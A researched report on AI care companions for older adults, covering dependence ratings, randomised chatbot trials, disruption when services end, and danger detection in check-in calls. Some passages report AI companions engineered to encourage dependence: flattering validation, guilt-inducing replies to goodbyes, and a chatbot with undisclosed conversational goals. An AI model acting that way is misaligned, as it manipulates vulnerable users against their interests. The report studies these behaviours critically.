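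One invented example in the rating instructions is an anxious person who has talked to the AI three or four times a week for six months. This counts as moderate because, without the AI, the person finds it harder to calm down but can still text a partner or do breathing exercises. A severe example is someone who sends more than 60 messages in a few hours, asking whether to get out of bed, what to wear and what to eat. High stakes raise the rating, and a single crisis can count as severe if the person refuses all other help.

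But the line between moderate and severe is blurred. One of the severe examples is a person with depression who felt "panicked" during an outage but kept up basic functioning, which doesn't fit the definition in the table. When the researchers checked the ratings against human judgements, more than 95% were within one level, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, so if the model wrongly rated one moderate case in ten as severe, it would inflate the severe count by about half.

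The frequencies also count conversations rather than people, so a severely dependent user who starts many conversations a day may be counted repeatedly. Other dependent users will be missed, because the model assessed each conversation separately and could not detect dependence that the user never mentioned. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, so the rate among people who use a chatbot for company is almost certainly higher.

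Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence. In most, the user still had some human support, but in about a quarter, human support was absent, estranged or rejected. Some users said that therapy or family had not helped. Others worried about reaching their message limit.

### Two users, three hours a day

Suppose Joan and Alice are both 81, live alone and talk to the same kind of tabletop robot for about three hours a day. Joan chats with hers while she cooks and does a quiz with it after lunch. She still goes to church on Sundays and rings her sister most evenings. When her internet fails for a weekend, she finds the flat too quiet, puts the radio on and grumbles to her sister.

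Alice used to ring her sister too, but she stopped because the robot never sounds tired of her. She means to go to bed at eleven but is often still talking at two. When her own connection fails for a weekend, she barely eats or sleeps. She has also been having chest pains, and she asks the robot whether they are serious instead of ringing her doctor.

Joan would score "none", or "mild" at most. Alice meets all four criteria and would probably score "severe". If the agency that supplied the robots looked only at hours of use, it would see two equally satisfied users. The outage revealed how badly Alice copes without the robot, but her sister could have noticed something weeks earlier, when the calls stopped.

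If Alice's sister had died, Alice would have just as little human support, but the robot would not have displaced any. The research team's category of collapsed support covers both situations, because it includes people whose support is simply absent. The difference is important for older users, because an agency could help Alice get back in touch with a living sister but would have to find her somebody new if her sister had died.

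### What four weeks with a chatbot can do

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot makes people dependent, which ratings of conversations can't do because people who were already struggling may have sought the chatbot out. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

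The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned a type of topic: personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice. This made nine groups. Participants completed a five-point scale of emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. A second scale measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

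People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable with other people. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of time, apart from a daily minimum, so this correlation doesn't show that longer use causes dependence. Someone who quarrelled with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, but that can't account for events later in the month.

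Random assignment makes the comparisons between versions more informative, but the differences were tiny. Dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice. The researchers also adjusted these figures for time spent with the chatbot, which the version affected, so the figures don't reflect random assignment alone. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If a pleasant voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, the adjustment would hide that effect.

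The trial also had few dependent participants. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of a chatbot's manner more directly. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Every weekday for four weeks, the participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama, an openly available language model.

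The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to or subtract from its internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions and talk about its supposed experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. By varying the amount, they produced five versions, from very cold to very friendly. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could access earlier conversations.

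Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, this separation distress was 6 points higher with the friendly versions than with the cold ones, and it rose faster. Meanwhile, the friendly versions became less appealing. Their lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth conversation. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

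Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a sign of a need that had grown all month. Both trials lasted only four weeks, far less than people keep a care companion, and the longer Jiangsu trial is not set to measure dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signals of "dependency formation", meaning that their separation distress rose while their liking for the chatbot fell. This figure is not a rate of dependence, because the two changes could occur together this often by chance. In the same classification, distress rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the changes were unrelated.

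The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person wanted it more while liking it less. When the friendly version was combined with emotional topics, it was one extra person in every 11. The friendly manner therefore seems to have caused this pattern in some people. But the pattern doesn't include losing control or giving up other support, so it is at most an early sign of dependence.

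People wanted the chatbot's company more but were not in better health. After a month, the friendly and cold versions had the same effect on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and their effects on loneliness and social contact did not clearly differ. Sharma and colleagues report that a second randomised trial, by Luettgau and others, including members of the same British team, also found no lasting benefit to well-being from AI conversations.

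The two large trials' results on personal topics seem to conflict. In the British trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points, whereas Fang and colleagues found in the OpenAI and MIT trial that personal topics slightly reduced dependence. The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference. The British comparison group had to discuss politics, while the one in the OpenAI and MIT trial could discuss anything, including their feelings.

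### From healthy adults to frail users

The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial was 40. If the ages roughly followed a bell curve, only about one in 40 participants was over 63. Older participants tended to end the trial more dependent, but that trend can't safely be extended to people in their eighties. The British sample was representative of the adult population, so it included more older people, but everyone in it could manage an online conversation every weekday.

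A frail user may be at greater risk because her companion is in the room all day and can start conversations, and she may have few other people to turn to. But an 80-year-old who treats the robot as a talking radio may be at less risk than a lonely 30-year-old. Neither trial can show which case is more typical.

Dementia makes dependence harder to measure. The questionnaires ask people how they feel when the chatbot is unavailable. A woman with dementia may not remember that her companion doll was away, even if she spent the whole afternoon searching for it, so someone else would have to record what she did.

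There is a little direct evidence from older users. Yoon, Lee and Sohn found excessive dependence among Hyodol users, and older users in Osaka were distressed after researchers took the robots away. That distress meets one criterion for dependence, but it doesn't show whether the robots had displaced other company.

Care programmes could learn more about dependence at little cost by recording how users manage when their companions break down and are sent for repair. Each time, a worker could note whether the user ate, slept and contacted anyone. Over a few hundred repairs, these records would give a better estimate of dependence among care users than the trials of younger adults can.

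### How design raises the risk

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups to study 18 Americans who turned to general chatbots for emotional support. They concluded that constant validation, human-like cues and the lack of a natural stopping point helped keep people reliant on the chatbots. Most participants had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One noticed this only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

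Vecchione and colleagues also cite research linking sustained exposure to flattering AI with less satisfaction in human company. This is one way validation could lead to displacement. If Alice gets used to a companion that always takes her side, an ordinary phone call with her sister may start to feel like an argument.

Developers may encourage this unintentionally. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of individual replies or conversations, and people tend to prefer a friendly manner at first. In the British trial, most of the friendly versions' advantage in engagement disappeared within a month, so ratings from a single conversation would overstate how much people like friendliness in the long run. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions.

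The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training process rewards replies that take over the user's judgement. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, they generated up to 32 answers and used a preference model, which is trained to predict good answers, to select the best one. This selection did not noticeably change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement.

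Chatbots are becoming friendlier. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, a moderately friendly version produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put some people off. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level. A developer who builds a care companion on such a model may get some of this friendliness without intending to.

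A more deliberate tactic is to appeal to users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, found guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes in companion apps. Their audit covered consumer apps, so it is not evidence that ElliQ or CareCall does the same.

Users also have less control over when they talk to a robot than over when they open an app. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to Day, a chatbot with undisclosed conversational goals. Its persistent questions made some people feel pushed, but they could always leave or ignore the chat. A person with poor mobility can't easily walk away from a robot that speaks to her in her living room.

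Public agencies usually pay for care companions, so the maker doesn't earn more when Alice stays up talking. But the maker still needs the agency to renew its contract, and Intuition Robotics advertises a count of daily interactions. By that measure, Alice's sleepless nights would look like a success.

### The hearing-aid argument

People who need a hearing aid may wear it all day, manage badly without it and get upset when it breaks, but nobody tries to wean them off it. A defender of Alice's robot could say that she has lost company as other people lose their hearing, and that the robot replaces some of that company. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found a similar disagreement among Reddit users over whether confiding in a chatbot is support or dependency.

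Sharma and colleagues partly agree with the defender. They point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but is just as able to live by her own values. They also think deferring to somebody else isn't harmful in itself, but becomes harmful if it leads a person to false beliefs or to choices that don't reflect what she cares about.

This argument works well for Joan but less well for Alice, because a hearing aid makes it easier to talk to other people, while Alice's robot has replaced her sister. A companion that reminded her about the lunch club and offered to ring her sister would be much more like a hearing aid. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the device affects the rest of her life, and how many hours she uses it is a poor guide to that.

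A hearing aid also keeps helping for as long as someone needs it. In the British trial, the friendly chatbots made people want more AI company without improving their well-being, but the participants weren't selected for loneliness, so many had little to gain. The lonely participants in Tokyo did improve over four weeks, although human operators wrote the robot's personal replies. It is still unclear whether an automated companion gives lonely people a lasting benefit, and the hearing-aid argument is much weaker if it doesn't.

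Comparing a companion to a carer is a weaker defence of dependence than it seems, because if a companion is like a carer, it needs the same kind of backup. People do depend on carers, often completely. But a good carer notices when a client has lost weight, disagrees with her when necessary and goes home at the end of a shift. A sensible care plan also includes cover for when the carer is ill, and a carer who became a client's only human contact would be a cause for concern.

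The argument is strongest when a person has nobody else. For most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, the chatbot filled gaps in their other support. Some could no longer afford therapy. One said of confiding in a chatbot, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through." Taking the chatbot away would not have given that person anyone to talk to, and what looks like overreliance may partly reflect missing care. But people with nobody else are also the worst affected when a companion fails. Adding human contact would help them more than removing the companion.

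### Measures that might limit dependence

Neither large trial tested time limits, pauses or encouragement to contact other people, so the evidence for these measures is indirect. There is better evidence for changing the companion's manner. In the British trial, people found the cold versions just as helpful as the friendly ones and felt less distress at parting. They also came to like the cold versions better over the month.

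Coldness also has risks. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt worse, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version. A lonely woman might also refuse to talk to a formal machine at all. If the claims to have feelings cause the distress, it would be better to drop them and keep the courtesy and humour. The trial can't show whether they do, because the steering vector changed all these traits together.

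Limiting the companion's memory seems less promising. Participants in the British trial easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. Shorter memory may still be worthwhile for privacy, though the user would lose the pleasure of being asked about her cat.

Having the companion encourage people in general terms to see friends may not be enough. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the text version reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages, more than either voice did, yet text users ended up slightly more dependent. The versions differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that encouragement backfires. Sharma and colleagues also describe severely dependent users who avoided other help even when Claude recommended it. Offering to call Alice's sister for her might work better than telling Alice that friends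 are important, and ElliQ can already place calls. A trial could compare the two approaches by counting the calls people make.

A daily time limit is simple to enforce but would apply equally to Joan and Alice. The correlation between longer use and dependence doesn't show that cutting the hours would help, and the worry about message limits among Claude users suggests that a limit can itself cause distress. It could also cut off someone who is frightened or ill at three in the morning. A gentler version would stop the companion from starting conversations after bedtime but let it answer when spoken to. This would reduce the temptation to stay up, and people could still get help.

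A pause could be a short reminder to take a break, which some laws now require, or a planned day without the companion. A day without it would also show how the user copes. But separation distress in the British trial rose as the end approached, so an announced pause could upset the people it is meant to protect. For a frail user, the safest day for a pause would be one when a relative or worker is visiting. Sharma and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, in which the AI periodically asks users how they are using it, but they have not tested this.

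These measures would be easier to aim at the right people if somebody could see who was becoming dependent. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The operator of a care companion is better placed to notice such patterns, because it may serve the same person for years. If Alice made her calls through the robot, the operator could see from the times alone that she had stopped ringing her sister and was talking to the robot past midnight. With her consent, it could tell a welfare worker without passing on anything she had said.

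## What happens when the companion changes or ends

Losing a care companion can mean losing company, reminders and a way to call for help at the same time. Fortune (2023) reported that when Dorothy Elicati fell in her TV room, her ElliQ responded to her call by dialling her neighbour, then her daughter. The Hyodol doll also combines these functions. In Uijeongbu, a city north of Seoul, holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*.

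Most research on these losses draws on Reddit posts by users of consumer apps. It covers grief much better than missed tablets or calls for help that nobody received.

### Five events

The table shows what a user would probably lose if her companion did all three jobs over the internet.

| Event | Company | Reminders | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outage | Stops for hours or days | Don't arrive, often without any sign | The companion can't call for help |
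| Update that alters the personality | The companion may seem like a stranger | Usually continue | Usually continue, but a user who stops talking to it gives it less to detect |
| End of public funding | Stops unless the user pays | Stop unless the user pays | Stop unless the user pays |
| Company's closure or sale | Ends at closure, or may change under a new owner | End at closure, and the schedule may vanish too | End at closure, or depend on the new owner |
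| User's move or death | May not follow her to a new home | May continue at the wrong times, or after her death | May go to the old address or to contacts who now live far away |

An outage is the shortest of these events but the easiest to overlook. A daughter who normally gets alerts from the companion only when something is wrong will assume that no alert means all is well. The operator can tell when a device has stopped connecting, so it could call the user or the user's emergency contact.

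When public funding ends, a user can lose a working robot even if the company that makes it is still in business. ElliQ's subscription starts at $40 a month according to Fortune (2026), while AARP reports a price of $60. If New York stopped paying, a user would need roughly $480 to $720 a year to keep the robot.

If a municipality supplied the companion, the user could lose it just by moving to another district. A move often follows a fall or a decline in health, so she may lose the companion in the same month as her home and neighbours.

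### When an update changes the personality

The best-studied update is Replika's from February 2023. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject", and users didn't know how long this would last. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

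De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Much of that increase came from people posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had barely moved in the same weeks of 2022. Some users wrote that they were "in crisis", and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

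The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. On a 100-point scale of mourning, Replika averaged 64, below a pet (75) but well above a favourite brand (47). These are predictions by enthusiasts, about half of whom regarded Replika as a partner, so they are a poor guide to how much an older person would mourn a care companion.

OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model that some ChatGPT users considered a friend. It restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a later study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that users talked more about loss and about wanting the old version back after both the Replika change and the GPT-5 launch.

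Neither case involved care users, and ElliQ and Hyodol don't offer erotic role play. But the maker of a care companion may also replace the language model inside it, and the new one may joke less or speak differently. A user with dementia might not recognise the changed companion, and might then ignore its reminders.

How people interpret the change seems to affect how they cope. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought they could get their companion back tended to keep trying to repair it, for instance by loading old conversations into another chatbot. One described being unable to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". People who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on, as were those who had ended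 it themselves. People who choose to leave may already be readier to move on, but the finding is a reason for makers to say clearly whether a change is permanent.

### When the company closes or is sold

The closure of Embodied, the American company behind Moxie, is the best-documented case involving a robot. Moxie cost $799 and was made for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. In December 2024 the company announced that an investor had withdrawn and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Videos showed children sobbing and pleading to save their friend. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* reports that some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees.

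Embodied told families in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would not work offline and no staff would remain to answer questions. It offered no refunds, though it hoped to prioritise recent buyers if it sold its assets. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure. It also said that no law required it to give notice, although China now has a rule on notice of termination. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the lack of a structured ending shifted the emotional and technical work to parents. An older person living alone may have nobody to do that work.

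Embodied's notice also said that nobody could reproduce Moxie's cloud services locally. The company later released OpenMoxie, a project meant to preserve the robot's basic functions without them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, call this damage control because it came late and required technical skill. They showed videos of the distressed children to 72 American adults, who most often held the company responsible. Participants split almost evenly on whether anyone should have to keep such a service running. One proposed that basic functions should never depend on the company's servers. For a care companion, that could mean storing the reminder schedule on the device, so that reminders would continue after the company closed, even if conversation stopped.

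The app for Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, closed in June 2025. Of the commercial closures discussed here, this is the closest to care use, but there is much less evidence about how Woebot's users reacted than about how Replika's did.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters for the general public, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for under-18s' accounts and data. The documented distress among users came earlier,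 after the company's 2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which some users called "absolute hell".

A sale can keep a companion running but also give an unfamiliar buyer everything the user has confided. Embodied's terms allowed a buyer to take over user data and decide how to use it. A care companion's data could include medicine schedules, emergency contacts and recordings about sleep and mood.

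### How large the reaction is

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 closures, updates and restrictions across 19 platforms. Half were responses to safety concerns, laws or other outside rules, so stricter regulation could cause more of these disruptions. The companies gave adequate notice in only ten cases and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in eight.

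For 19 of these events, the researchers used software to classify the language of about seven million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. The second estimate is less certain because its interval includes the possibility of no change. If 20 posts in 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, a rise of that size would add about two.

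Practical help from the company seemed to matter. Where the company offered none, the immediate rise in the odds of lonely language was 49% greater (interval 7% to 108%). The gap narrowed at a rate that would close it in about ten days. The help may not explain the whole difference, because companies that offer it may also handle closures better in other ways.

Advance notice of a shutdown made no clear difference to users' immediate reactions. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because Do and colleagues classed as adequate both the few days given to Moxie's owners and the week given to users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. They also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning reduced feelings of loss when an AI interaction ended, especially among the most attached people.

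This evidence doesn't cover people who can't post on Reddit, such as those with advanced dementia. A classifier of emotional language also wouldn't detect a missed dose of medication.

### When older people lose a companion

Most of the direct evidence from care users comes from the ends of trials. Participants in Osaka became distressed when their robot was taken away, and psychiatric symptoms returned after the Kabochan trial.

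These cases show that an older person can find it hard to give up a companion even after a short loan. Someone who has relied on one for five years and expected to keep it may take the loss much harder. Researchers who lend companions could learn more by visiting participants a month after collecting the devices and asking about missed medicine as well as mood.

### What a planned ending would contain

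Before it hands out the first device, a public agency could agree with the maker on how the service will end. The notice period should give the agency enough time to replace everything the companion does. If the agency needs six weeks to visit 300 users and fit alarm pendants, a week's notice from the maker is too short. Users also need notice, in plain words that state whether the change is permanent. However, participants in the British chatbot trial grew more distressed as the end approached, so a frail user may do better hearing the news from someone she knows a few weeks ahead rather than months ahead.

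A worker should replace the alert route first, because a gap there is the most dangerous. The worker could install a pendant alarm while the companion still works, have the user press it, and check that somebody answers. Reminders come next. The worker could copy the schedule into a phone alarm or arrange for the pharmacy to pack each day's tablets separately, then check for a week or two whether the user takes the tablets without the companion's prompt.

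The companionship should taper off only after that. The companion could start fewer conversations each week but still answer whenever the user spoke to it. This idea is plausible but untested, and it could go wrong. When Replika's companions suddenly began refusing a topic, many users felt rejected. A woman who doesn't know why her robot has gone quiet may think it is ill or that she has offended it, so somebody has to explain the change, and explain it again if she forgets.

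Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a farewell in which the companion invites users to end the relationship once they have grown more confident with other people. They designed it for general users. It doesn't suit an 88-year-old who is losing her companion because her council has run out of money, since it would be untrue to tell her that she is ready to move on. Hyodol is scripted as a dependent grandchild, so the most important part of its farewell might be reassuring the user that she isn't abandoning anyone.

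How a companion switches off also deserves some thought. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which people watched an industrial robot arm turn off. A well-designed closing movement left them with a neutral or even pleasant impression, which some called "calming". They had no history with the arm, so the result suggests only that a doll should not shut off in the middle of a sentence.

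Some users may want to keep the silent device. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after their children had outgrown it. A user with dementia might instead think a silent doll has died. Her family would be better able than the maker to judge which reaction is more likely.

A person should visit on the day the service stops and again within the next fortnight, when distress appears greatest in the Reddit data. The visitor could also go through the records with the user, who might want to pass her medicine schedule to a new provider, keep a few stories for her grandchildren and delete the rest. She could not do this if the service only let her export or erase everything at once.

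### Robots and records after the owner dies

Unless somebody tells the operator that a user has died, the companion may carry on as before. A widower could hear the robot call his wife to take her tablets the next morning. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) divides the life of a personalised robot into stages, and the tasks of the final stage include stopping such leftover behaviour and deleting or archiving the user's data. If the couple shared the robot, though, closing her account could also end his reminders.

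Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is studying what should happen to these robots, and to the secrets and personal data they hold, after their owners die. Older people are helping to shape the answers in the study, which Xie is conducting at the University of Manitoba. "We don't know the answers," Xie said in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026). The study was still under way in October 2026.

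MeBo is a voice companion that helps older adults talk through their memories and remembers them between conversations. Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026), in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, designed it with 11 older people and tested it with 20 others. Users can inspect, correct and delete what it has stored, and they decide how family members take part. The tests still raised concerns about who may see the memories and what happens to them after the user dies or MeBo is discontinued.

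Relatives may treasure a recording of their mother describing her wedding, but she may also have told the companion what she thought of her son's divorce, perhaps because she believed nobody else would hear it. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people deliberately leave some stories untold to protect their relationships. Automatically giving the family every recording would override that choice, while automatically deleting them all could destroy the only recording of the wedding story.

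The user could settle much of this herself by choosing, when she receives the companion, who may have each kind of record. She should be able to change her choices later, since she can't yet know what she will tell it. If she leaves no instructions, a reasonable default might be to let her executor retrieve practical records, such as the medicine log, and to delete private conversations unless she marked them for sharing.

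Deletion may also be incomplete. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that the European right to be forgotten may be impossible to fulfil if a company has used someone's data to train a model. The operator could erase the wedding story from its files and still have a model trained on it. The simplest safeguard is to keep users' conversations out of training, because nobody can reliably remove them after a death.

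## How danger is detected when nobody is present

Even a very accurate care companion will raise more false alarms than true ones, because hardly any of the people it talks to on a given day are in danger. But the true alerts can matter a great deal. In late 2024, Chung Yun-hee, a woman in her seventies on the outskirts of Seoul, was vomiting in her bathroom when she got an automated check-in call from Naver. She managed a few strained words and hung up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’*.

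### What each signal can show

Chung's words, her voice and the abrupt end of the call could each have set off that alert. Companions and the sensors some agencies install alongside them detect danger from six main kinds of signal.

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | A symptom, a fall, low mood or a wish to die | The user may not mention the problem, or the software may mishear it |
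| Voice | Changes in loudness, pace or pauses that can accompany illness or loneliness | A cold or a poor phone line also changes a voice |
| Unanswered call | A break in routine | The user may be out, asleep or tired of the calls |
| Missed reminders | Forgetfulness or illness, especially if the number is rising | People often do the task without confirming it |
| Door, water or electricity sensors | Nobody is using the home normally | The user may be away |
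| Fall sensors | A fall or a long period without movement | They cover only the rooms where someone has installed them |

Waiting for someone to stop replying is a slow way to detect danger. In *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave smart speakers to 100 older Koreans for six months. The speaker asked simple questions every day, but by default it flagged a person only after three days without a reply, and staff followed up on working days. Someone who answered on Thursday morning, fell that evening and couldn't call out might wait until Monday for help.

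Sensors can shorten the wait before someone notices danger. In Hefei, China, a lower-level alert is triggered when a door stays unopened for 24 hours, and a higher-level one after 48 hours, according to China National Radio's *智能门锁、用水检测预警* (2026). People's Daily Online's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that one of the city's districts has such devices in the homes of more than 600 older people living alone. In June the system flagged a woman whose door had not moved for 48 hours. Community workers phoned, got no answer and went to her home, then learned from relatives that she was in hospital with a lung complaint.

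A district of Shanghai monitors water meters, and an operator phones anyone who uses less than 10 litres in a day. The meters produced 953 alerts in a recent month, about 30 a day, usually because the home was empty while the person was travelling, staying with their children or urgently admitted to hospital. Seoul's Yeongdeungpo district uses plugs that measure electricity and light and send an alert if nothing changes for a set period, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conversation with Artificial Intelligence... Yeongdeungpo-gu Operates 'Smart AI Check-in Service'*.

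Radar can detect a fall within minutes without filming anyone. A neighbourhood in Nanjing has put it in the homes of 87 older people living alone, and workers there have helped three people who fell, China National Radio reports. Without counts of false alarms and missed falls, those rescues show only that the radar sometimes works. A six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur could supply such counts. It is to put radar and thermal sensors in up to 50 homes, according to AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026).

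Some designers combine several signals. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) presents a four-legged robot that sets a deadline for escalation when it detects possible danger. Further evidence can only bring the deadline forward, but the user can confirm that she is safe. The robot followed its intended steps in all 25 staged physical tests, but its developers have not yet measured false alarms in everyday settings.

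### From a sentence to an alert

An old man says, "I'm so weak I'm ready to die," during a check-in call with his television on loud. Before anyone receives an alert, software has to detect when he has finished speaking, turn the sound into text, score the text for risk and compare the score with a threshold.

Detection can fail before the man finishes his sentence, because voice systems usually treat a silence as the end of a speaker's turn. Viranda and colleagues set their assistant, ARC, to wait three seconds because older people often pause for longer. If the man stops for four seconds after "I'm so weak", a system with that setting may reply before he gets to the rest. Naver's service occasionally cuts people off midsentence.

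The next step is speech recognition, which a loud television can disrupt. Naver's staff know this problem well because many older people keep the television on. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that recognition is also weaker for older people whose speech is hesitant or monotone. The system may miss the word "die", or pick up a threat from a television drama.

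Dementia makes speech recognition even less reliable. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two versions of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans reading out commands. Whisper made roughly 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, though the larger version narrowed the gap. People with mild cognitive impairment fared no worse than those with normal cognition. Quieter speech led to more errors, which is worrying because someone who is ill may well speak quietly.

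A language model or a simpler classifier then scores the text, say 0.6 on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 1. Nobody can tell from the words alone what the man means. Chung Hae-jin, who supervises Naver's service in Gyeonggi province, says that "ready to die" is often a figure of speech, and that staff who follow up often find the person "as cheerful as a lark". Knowing that he says it every week would help, though a man who has joked about dying for years can also come to mean it.

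His remark raises an alert if the agency has set the threshold at 0.5, but not if it has set it at 0.7. The software can also refer a case to staff when its confidence is low. CareCall's first version, which Naver built in 2020 to ask people exposed to the coronavirus about symptoms, sent a record to public health staff if someone reported a symptom or if the software's confidence was low, as Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) explain in *CareCall*.

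Even a correct transcript can produce a misleading alert. When a user with a fractured rib reported discomfort, the social worker's screen showed "pain around the chest" in red, which could equally describe a heart attack.

A system that listens for a fixed emergency phrase doesn't have to interpret what a person means, but it can still mishear them. In Jang and colleagues' study, participants could say "Help me" to a speaker to reach a control centre staffed around the clock. The speakers triggered three such alarms in six months, all from misheard speech. No real emergency occurred, so the study couldn't measure how often the speakers would miss a genuine call for help.

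Some dangers go undetected because the user says too little. *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of transcripts from two check-in services in Seoul. People who gave longer answers used words for pain, anxiety and resignation about three times as often as those who gave shorter ones, even allowing for how much more they said. Both groups expressed polite gratitude at nearly the same rate, so a welfare worker can learn very little from "I'm fine, thank you". Yesil also concludes that scripted calls suppress signs of distress. That may be true, but the study did not assign anyone to a type of call, and people in more distress might have more to say.

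### Why most alerts are false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that trigger an alert. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe calls that trigger one. The person answering the alerts cares most about the share of alerts that are real, which depends heavily on how common emergencies are.

If a service makes 10,000 calls and 10 of the people it reaches are in real danger, a system with a sensitivity of 95% detects 9 or 10 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also raises alerts for about 200 of the 9,990 people who are safe, so fewer than 5% of its alerts are real. The table varies these assumptions while keeping the sensitivity at 95%.

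| Emergencies per 10,000 calls | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9.5 | 90 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by more than half still leaves nine in ten alerts false. Calling people at much higher risk helps more, as the last row shows.

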